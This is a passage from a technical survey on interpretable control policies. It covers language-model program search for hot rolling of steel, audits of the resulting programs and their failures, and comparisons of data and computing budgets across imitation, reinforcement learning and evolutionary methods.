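*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a less familiar problem, the hot rolling of steel. A rolling mill squeezes a hot steel slab to a target thickness in several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The steel should also end with the right temperature and grain size, in few passes and without overloading the mill.

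The search follows a single lineage of programs instead of maintaining a population. In each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro (or the smaller Flash model, in three runs) describes several strategies in words, picks one and turns it into code. The simulator tests the program on eight jobs and reports each part of the reward separately. While the results keep improving, the model is told to make a small change to the weakest part. After too many iterations without progress, it is told to try something radically different. The prompt includes the simulator's source code, the reward function and notes on metallurgy.

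Over 52 runs and 730 iterations, the best program had an average reward of 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written rule. The rule removes 80% of the permitted thickness per pass, always waits ten seconds and looks up the speed in a six-level table. Most of the improvement was in temperature, where the average error fell from 38.8 to 7.7 degrees. However, on a larger set of 81 jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times and the rule four times. The reward penalised such passes but did not forbid them.

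Only one run found that program. The median run's best program scored 30.4, well below the hand-written rule, so anyone who tried a single run would probably have concluded that the method doesn't work. Siboni and colleagues therefore studied how to divide a fixed number of iterations between continuing a run and starting a new one. With 40 iterations, 40 independent first attempts give an expected best score of 36.4, while the best mix of longer runs gives 45.4, so feedback improves on the language model's first guess. But half the runs found their best program by the fourth iteration, and runs of 30 iterations wasted some of those iterations. Runs of 10 to 20 iterations did about as well as any allocation.

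A user with a new problem won't know the best run length in advance. The Luby schedule, a standard method from the theory of randomised algorithms, mixes many short runs with a few long ones, here 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10 and 20 iterations, and so on. Its expected time to success is within a logarithmic factor of that for the best fixed length. One campaign using this schedule reached 51.6 in 160 iterations. Of the simulated campaigns built from the 52 runs, 22% reached 55.5.

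Restarts did not produce much variety. The language model kept proposing thermomechanical controlled processing, the conventional way of managing grain size through the timing of deformation and temperature. Asking for radical departures rarely helped, and in one long run three of the four departures scored between −80 and −89. In a second Luby campaign, later runs were shown the best programs so far. The median score rose from 34.4 to 43.2, but the best score fell from 51.6 to 48.3. With only one campaign of each kind, the difference may be chance, though it would be expected if shared examples make the proposals more alike.

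The programs still differed enough in detail to complement each other. Siboni and colleagues chose portfolios of four, adding at each step the program that helped most where those already chosen were weak. For every new job, the simulator runs all four and keeps the best result. On 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, a portfolio scored 58.7, compared with 41.8 for the best single program and 37.2 for the hand-written rule. However, an engineer has to read four programs instead of one, and the choice among them depends on the simulator's accuracy.

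### 174 proofs and a stalled slab

Siboni and colleagues also built an automatic audit and ran it on 174 programs, 18 from the most successful run and 156 from the first Luby campaign. The audit scans the code for forbidden operations, computes the range of possible outputs, tries to prove or refute properties with the solver Z3, and runs the program on 207 test inputs. Of the eleven properties that describe good rolling, three concern safety: a pass must not make the steel thinner than the target, must not exceed the mill's limit on thickness removed, and must not be negative.

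Z3 proved the three safety properties for all 174 programs. Every program picks its reduction from a list of permitted values that the simulator supplies, so the proof amounts only to showing that every value on that list is safe. It doesn't cover the force and torque limits, which the best program exceeded more often than the simple rule did.

Two of the audit's checks were faulty. The first compared a formula with itself and so "proved" a property for all 174 programs. The corrected version proved it for 98. The second kept out-of-date values for code it couldn't translate, and "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. One of those 63 was the best program, which violates this property.

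On five of the 42 unfamiliar jobs, the best program never finished. In one of them, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm and got as far as 5.400015 mm, with 3.400015 mm left to remove. The permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest was 3.4 mm. The program makes its finishing pass only if the remaining thickness is no more than the largest permitted reduction, and here it was 0.000015 mm too much. The program therefore fell through to its next rule, which asked for a gentle pass of

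$$5.4\,(1-e^{-0.1})\approx0.5\text{ mm}.$$

The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so nothing changed and the program repeated the same request until it reached the limit of 25 passes.

The fault did not show up in the search reward because none of the eight jobs used to compute it triggered the fault. The safety proofs could not catch it either, because a program that never rolls satisfies all three properties. Siboni and colleagues suggest also requiring the program to make progress by removing at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is permitted. The portfolio from the same run failed on only one of the 42 jobs, and the portfolio from the Luby campaign finished all of them.

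### Results with current models

Language models have improved a great deal since those experiments. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, 2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of each simulator and up to 1,600 trial episodes. The agent decided what to test and rewrite. Its programs beat standard reinforcement learning networks on 15 of 16 tasks. On Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, they averaged 290, compared with 228 for PPO. The programs did less well on tasks that required precise control and let the agent study only recorded data. On nine such tasks with simulated walking robots, they averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

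A language model can write a controller's structure and leave the constants to an ordinary numerical optimiser, which is well suited to setting them. *Code to Control* (2026) takes this approach. On all six Atari games, its programs outscored PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps, and on three they still outscored PPO after 20 million steps. The Pong controller took seven calls to the language model. Even a fairly weak language model can write a program that plays about as well as a stronger model choosing each move itself. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.87 across 16 text games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.84 when it reasoned at length about every move.

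### Can anyone still read the code?

In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted the functions and branches in programs that current agents wrote. On simple control tasks, GPT-5.5's programs had on average about nine functions and nine branches. On tasks that required interpreting images or remembering a map, they had 30 functions and 68 branches. A reader can follow one decision through such a program, but checking how all the branches interact is harder.

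Comments make long code look easier to understand than it is. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to review the MLES programs, and the students said they understood the code and found the comments particularly helpful. In the best racing program, one comment describes a "gradual increase" of the throttle on straights. The line adds 0.05 to the throttle, but the program resets the throttle to zero at every step, so on a straight at normal speed it stays at 0.05. The program also computes where the grass and the kerbs are but never uses either result. The lander program in Guo and colleagues' paper has a similar flaw, at least in the simplified excerpt they print. The rules under the heading "low altitude" don't test altitude, so they also apply higher up whenever no earlier rule has fired.

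These programs are transparent in that a person can read the whole decision rule. The rolling program stalls because of a single comparison near the top of a short listing. After the slab stuck, the researchers could trace the cause to that line and propose a check for it. Nobody would have done that with a neural network's weights. But neither the readable code nor the audit prevented the failure, and only tests on unfamiliar jobs exposed it.

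### Discovery or recall

Lunar Lander, cart-pole and the Atari games appear in many tutorials and public code repositories, so a language model that writes a controller for them may be reproducing one from its training data. The first lander controller in Hu and colleagues' experiments has the same formulas and constants as the demonstration controller in the simulator's public source code, but a person supplied it, and the experiments openly used it as the starting point for the search.

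A less obvious case is Bipedal Walker, one of the tasks where Zhang and colleagues let the agent read the source code. They describe how the agent stopped its robot from falling by lowering a forward-speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. The public source file for Bipedal Walker contains a demonstration walker that uses a speed constant of 0.29 in two rules of the same kind, so the agent most likely adapted that walker. This may also explain why source access helped most on Bipedal Walker, where the average was 296 with access and 236 without. Across all 16 tasks, access helped on eight, hurt on three and made no difference on five. Agents without access may still have known these simulators from training, so the comparison doesn't measure recall.

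Researchers have tested for recall more directly on other kinds of problem. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which looks for equations in data, replaces all variable names with neutral labels so that the language model cannot recognise a famous system. Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 well-known physics equations, which the paper interprets as a sign of recall. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs of known programming problems and found that language models sometimes still gave the answer for the original input. A similar test for controllers would hide the names of the state features, shuffle the actions and change the gravity or the engine power. A controller recalled from memory should then fail at first, and researchers could measure how quickly feedback repairs it.

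Some of Zhang and colleagues' results come close to this. They changed how much of a grid world the agent could see, which broke most of the programs, and let the language model revise each one once without new trials. With a smaller view, success on the four puzzles returned to between 98.7% and 100%. Adapting a program written for battles of eight units against nine was less reliable. One revision won 94% of battles with ten against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. The language model can evidently adapt a program to new conditions, but not always without feedback.

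The language model is less likely to have recalled a finished program for hot rolling, because the simulator interface and the reward were specific to the study. But the strategies were textbook ones, and the prompt included notes on the subject. The model seems to have recalled an approach and then fitted it to the reward.

### Evolution or imitation of engineers

The systems of Hu and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues are evolutionary in the ordinary sense, since they keep a population, vary it and select by score. The rolling search and the coding agents also keep whatever scores best, but they work more like one programmer revising a draft. None of these methods is imitation learning as earlier sections used the term, because no teacher labels states with actions and programs are scored by their return, not by their resemblance to an expert's work. The imitation gap therefore has no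 direct counterpart here.

Imitation enters these methods through the programs that the language model proposes. The model learned to write code from human code, and the search can score only the controllers it proposes. It may never write an unconventional controller, even one that is short, readable and better than all the others, whereas random variation is not biased toward convention. People also contribute through the prompts and ready-made functions they provide. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports on tests in which twelve leading models wrote robot-control code, and their success fell sharply when the researchers removed the building blocks that people had designed.

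## What each method costs in data, models and computation

The language-model search for rolling programs used at most 32,000 simulator steps. The evolutionary search for cart-pole equations simulated about 100 billion. That does not make the first search three million times more efficient, because the two figures count different things. The term "sample efficiency" often merges five separate costs:

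- real steps on the system that the policy will control, which take real time and can damage equipment
- simulated steps, on a hand-built simulator or a learned world model
- teacher queries, each of which gives the right action for one state
- knowledge of the transition model, from none at all to a full table of probabilities
- computing time.

Nearly all the experiments described so far ran in simulators, which stood in for a real system. Those environment steps take computing time if an equally good simulator is available, and hours on the real system otherwise.

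### What a learner gets from each observation

A teacher's label directly specifies which action to take. A reward gives noisy information about one step and the steps before it, and an episode's total score combines the effects of all its actions.

For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps, and each step's reward includes random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. At some steps the policy must choose between two actions, and the better one adds 0.1 to that step's reward. With $n$ observations of each action, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Suppose also that the learner picks an action only when this difference is at least two standard errors.

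| The choice affects | Teacher's label | Each step's reward | Episode total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step per episode | 1 episode | 800 episodes per action | 80,000 episodes per action |
| every step | 1 step | 8 episodes per action | 8 episodes per action |

In the first row, the total includes the noise of all 100 steps, so its standard deviation is 10 and the learner needs 100 times as many episodes. In the second row, the same rule governs every step, so the better action adds 10 to the total, and eight episodes are enough with either kind of feedback.

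This explains much of why evolution works well for very small policies. A short equation applies the same few weights at every step, as in the second row. A large tree with rarely visited leaves is closer to the first row. Custode and Iacca argue that a search that ignores the rewards of individual steps may be slow, which is why their trees learn leaf actions by Q-learning. The example favours methods that use step rewards, though, because its actions have no later consequences. If an action affects the reward only 50 steps later, a policy-gradient method also has to add up those 50 noisy rewards, unless its critic predicts them well.

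The best-known comparison of the two kinds of feedback is *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Its method added random noise to all the weights of a neural network and moved the weights towards the versions that scored best. On most Atari games this matched A3C, a policy-gradient method of the time, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data. It used roughly a third of the computation, because it needed no derivatives and no critic. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned large language models in the same way and reported better sample efficiency than reinforcement learning. Both papers concern neural networks, so these efficiency results don't carry over to a tree with five nodes.

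### How much a teacher saves

A combination lock task shows how many episodes a teacher can save. The agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward comes after the last correct one. A teacher can label all 20 states in a single episode, while an agent that acts at random needs about $2^{20}$ episodes, or roughly a million, to get its first reward. An evolutionary method that uses only the return has the same problem, since every candidate except the right one scores zero.

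But an agent that remembers where each episode ended needs at most 21 episodes, because it can infer the right action at a step from each failure there. The teacher's advantage over well-organised exploration is therefore fairly modest, though it is enormous over blind exploration.

The theory behind VIPER says how the copy's error depends on the teacher's labels, but it is a poor guide to budgets. The guarantee of Bastani and colleagues asks for a number of rounds on the order of

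$$\ell_{\max}^{2}\,H^{2}\log(1/\delta),$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $\ell_{\max}$ the largest weighted loss from a mistake and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In 200-step cart-pole a single mistake can cost up to 200. Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, that makes $200^2\cdot200^2$, or 1.6 billion rounds. For Pong they ran 80.

The guarantee also takes the teacher as given, and labels are worth less when the student is too small to follow them.

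The time it takes to get a label depends on who or what supplies it. A trained network labels a state almost instantly. A person working nonstop at one label per second would need 54 days to supply 4.7 million labels, the most that VIPER could use in one of the experiments below. Optimisation programs fall between the two. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) gave two kinds of imitation the same 4,000 simulated episodes, with neural networks as the students. With every type of expert, students had lower costs when the expert labelled the states they visited than when they learned from fixed demonstrations. With one of the experts, however, this more than doubled the training time.

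### The bill for each method

The table gives the main budget from one typical experiment per method. The environment steps took place in a simulator, except for the recorded transitions.

| Method and example | Environment steps | Steps on a learned model | Teacher labels | Knowledge of the dynamics | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMDT, 13 small MDPs | 0 | 0 | 0 | every probability and reward | 2 seconds to over 2 hours |
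| VIPER, 17 tasks | 10 million for the teacher, about 4.7 million for the copy | 0 | up to 4.7 million | none | up to 8 hours |
| Iterative bounding MDP with PPO, cart-pole | up to 3.2 million | 0 | 0 | range of each feature | one neural training run |
| DTPO, 17 tasks | 15 million | 0 | 0 | none | usually 2 hours at most |
| SYMPOL, control tasks | 1 million per run | 0 | 0 | none | under 30 seconds per run |
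| PROPEL, racing | laps for training and for copying | 0 | one per step while copying | none | repeated neural training |
| Equations evolved for return, cart-pole | 10,000 recorded | $10^{11}$ | 0 | learned from the recordings | heavy, but easy to split up |
| Equations fitted to a network, cart-pole | the same 10,000 | enough to train the teacher | 70,000 | learned from the recordings | heavy, but easy to split up |
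| Evolved trees with Q-learning, cart-pole | up to $10^{8}$ | 0 | 0 | none | heavy, but easy to split up |
| Language-model search, hot rolling | up to 32,000 | 0 | 0 | simulator's source code | 4.1 hours |

The gap between real and simulated data is widest for the equations. Hein and colleagues recorded about four minutes of cart-pole, or 10,000 transitions of 0.025 seconds each. They applied random pushes in stretches of 100 steps, each starting with the pole leaning by up to 40 degrees. On a physical cart, someone would have had to set up about 100 such starts by hand. A fifth of the data went to validation and testing, which left 8,000 transitions for training the world model.

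The search then scored 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, from 1,000 starting states and for 100 steps each:

$$1{,}000\times1{,}000\times1{,}000\times100=10^{11}.$$

This figure is nominal because some candidates pass unchanged into the next generation and need no new score, while adjusting constants requires scoring extra copies. On a real cart, $10^{11}$ steps would take 79 years. The world model generated ten million steps for every recorded one, but its accuracy limits the quality of the result. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off for model-based methods in general, which need fewer real interactions but are more complex and depend on accurate modelling.

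Fitting equations to the network also took many evaluations, nominally $10{,}000\times1{,}000\times70{,}000=7\times10^{11}$. That was seven times as many as the search for equations with high return, although each evaluation took less computation because it didn't use the world model. On the industrial benchmark, the ratio of evaluations was 100 to 1.

Evolutionary methods scored trees by running them in the environment. On cart-pole, Custode and Iacca scored 200 trees in each of 100 generations, with ten episodes per tree. At 500 steps per episode, this is at most 100 million steps, though a tree that drops the pole early uses far fewer. For harder tasks, the settings in Custode's doctoral thesis give a limit of 400 million steps for axis-aligned trees on mountain car. The limit for Lunar Lander is 10 billion steps (100 trees, 100 generations, up to 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps),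 but early stopping lowers the actual number.

A SYMPOL run is short by comparison. Marton and colleagues trained each tree for a million steps, which took less than 30 seconds in a fast simulator and would take about seven hours on a physical cart. They also tried 60 combinations of settings for every task. If each trial lasted a million steps, tuning added 60 million steps per task, which would take about half an hour in the simulator or 17 days on the cart.

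Published budgets usually leave out tuning. Custode and Iacca tuned their settings by hand, and Hein and colleagues found their population sizes by experiment. Vos and Verwer tried learning rates from 0.01 to 10 and batches of 5,000 to 100,000 steps while developing DTPO. Their figure of 15 million steps excludes those trials and the separate batches on which DTPO tests its rounded trees every ten rounds. If the test batches are as large as the training batches, they add 1.5 million steps.

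The rolling search used few simulator steps because the language model did most of the computation. Siboni and colleagues ran 160 iterations on eight jobs of at most 25 passes each, or at most $160\times8\times25=32{,}000$ steps. An iteration averaged about 92 seconds, most of it spent on the language model, since simulating a job takes well under a second. In their 30-iteration runs, the model typically read 5.7 million tokens (word fragments) and wrote 129,000. The search also had access to the simulator's source code, so the knowledge it used is closer to OMDT's than to SYMPOL's.

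The number of iterations that search needs also rises steeply with the target reward. With the best restart interval for each target, it takes an expected 20 iterations to reach a reward of 40, just below the hand-written rule's 41.0, and 76 to reach 50. All 52 runs together took about 27 hours, and only one found the best program.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

None of these experiments compares imitation, direct reinforcement learning and evolution at an equal budget, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so. The existing comparisons cover at most two of the three methods.

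Vos and Verwer's comparison comes closest to matching the budgets of imitation and direct learning. VIPER and its teacher used about 14.7 million steps and DTPO used 15 million, and neither was clearly ahead overall. The match is approximate because the 4.7 million steps for copying the teacher assume episodes of 1,000 steps, while a cart-pole episode lasts 500 at most. Vos and Verwer chose generous budgets because they cared more about policy quality than sample efficiency, so their results don't show which method would lead after one million steps.

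Marton and colleagues did use one million, both for SYMPOL and for the networks whose behaviour the distilled trees copied. The copying added only a little over 1%, so the budgets in this test were also nearly equal. SYMPOL did best on some tasks but not all.

Marton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with A2C, a less stable policy-gradient algorithm. SYMPOL and the networks still scored 500 on cart-pole, but the trees copied from the networks fell from 446 and 476 to 295 and 223. Teachers with the same return can evidently differ in how easy they are to copy. They suspect that the A2C networks had learned less settled policies. On continuous mountain car, the A2C network scored 0 and its copies did no better, while SYMPOL reached 58. With a fixed budget, imitation therefore risks spending steps on training a bad teacher.

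Studies that compare evolutionary methods with another method on an equal budget usually choose a neural network for the comparison. Genetti and colleagues matched the number of simulator runs, and Hu and colleagues matched the number of training episodes. Neither experiment included a tree trained by imitation or by gradient. Siboni and colleagues chose not to compare with neural reinforcement learning, arguing that the policy classes and sample budgets differ.

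The ranking of these methods could depend on whether the budget is set in steps or in running time. A million cart-pole steps are enough for one SYMPOL run, 100 of DTPO's 1,500 rounds, or, if every tree keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps, one of the 100 generations in Custode and Iacca's method. A limit on steps would therefore favour the gradient-based methods, but a limit on running time might not. BASIL, the evolutionary search for rule lists, found a perfect cart-pole policy in under 4 seconds, although on different hardware from SYMPOL's.

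### When a good teacher already exists

When a teacher is already available, imitation takes the fewest steps to produce a first readable policy. Kohler and colleagues used such teachers and trained each student for 50,000 or 100,000 steps, at most a tenth of a SYMPOL run, although their 40,000 students together took between 2 and 4 billion steps. In Vos and Verwer's set-up, an existing teacher would cut VIPER's total from 14.7 million steps to 4.7 million, less than a third of DTPO's.

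The imitation gap remains, so it seems sensible to use part of the saving to measure the return of several copies of different sizes and improve the best one by pruning or evolution.

### When only recordings exist

DAgger, VIPER, SYMPOL and DTPO all require running unfinished policies, which nobody will allow on a working turbine. The usable methods then depend on what the recordings contain. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that demonstration data typically consist of states and actions without rewards. Such data are enough for behavioural cloning, but not for finding out whether a different action would have been better. The cloned policy also copies the operator's habits, and nobody can ask the operator what to do in the new states the policy reaches.

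If the recordings also include rewards and next states, an engineer can fit a world model and train policies on it. In Hein and colleagues' work, the model reduced the need for real data, not evolution, and they trained their neural policy on the same model. SYMPOL or DTPO could in principle run on it too, probably with far fewer than $10^{11}$ steps. Model steps take little computation, so the main limit is the model's accuracy. A long search gives any method more chances to exploit the model's errors.

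### When a simulator exists

When the simulator is fast, computing time matters much more than the number of environment steps. Imitation is then much less attractive, because training the interpretable policy directly may take no longer than training a teacher. Vos and Verwer report that DTPO, a direct method, usually finished within two hours, while VIPER, an imitation method, could take eight, mostly to train the teacher. They add that better-integrated code would make VIPER considerably faster.

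Evolutionary methods run faster on parallel hardware because separate processors can score the members of a generation at the same time. The generations must still run one after another, which is one reason Hein and colleagues preferred large populations to long runs.

A slow simulator changes the ranking of the methods again. If one rolling job took a minute to simulate, the 1,280 jobs in the language-model search would take 21 hours, while a million steps of a gradient method, at 25 passes per job, would take four weeks. The language model's prior knowledge is then worth using, provided that it knows something about the task.

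### When the MDP is fully known

On a small problem with known dynamics, the exact solver can be the fastest option as well as the best. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, OMDT proved its depth-3 tree optimal on seven problems, and on six of them it finished before VIPER did. On XOR, OMDT took 50 seconds and VIPER took about 2,000. VIPER was slow because it repeatedly played out episodes to evaluate its trees, even though the transition table was available. On tic-tac-toe, which has many more states, VIPER was faster.

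An unknown MDP can also be estimated from data. The 12×12 Frozen Lake has 144 states and four actions, which make 576 state-action pairs. Trying each pair 100 times would take 57,600 steps and estimate the slip probabilities with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. DTPO used 15 million steps on that lake and still seldom reached the goal. OMDT could work from the estimated probabilities instead, though any proof would then apply to the estimated MDP and not to the lake itself. This approach also requires being able to place the agent on any square, because an agent that starts in the corner and moves at random will seldom get past the holes.
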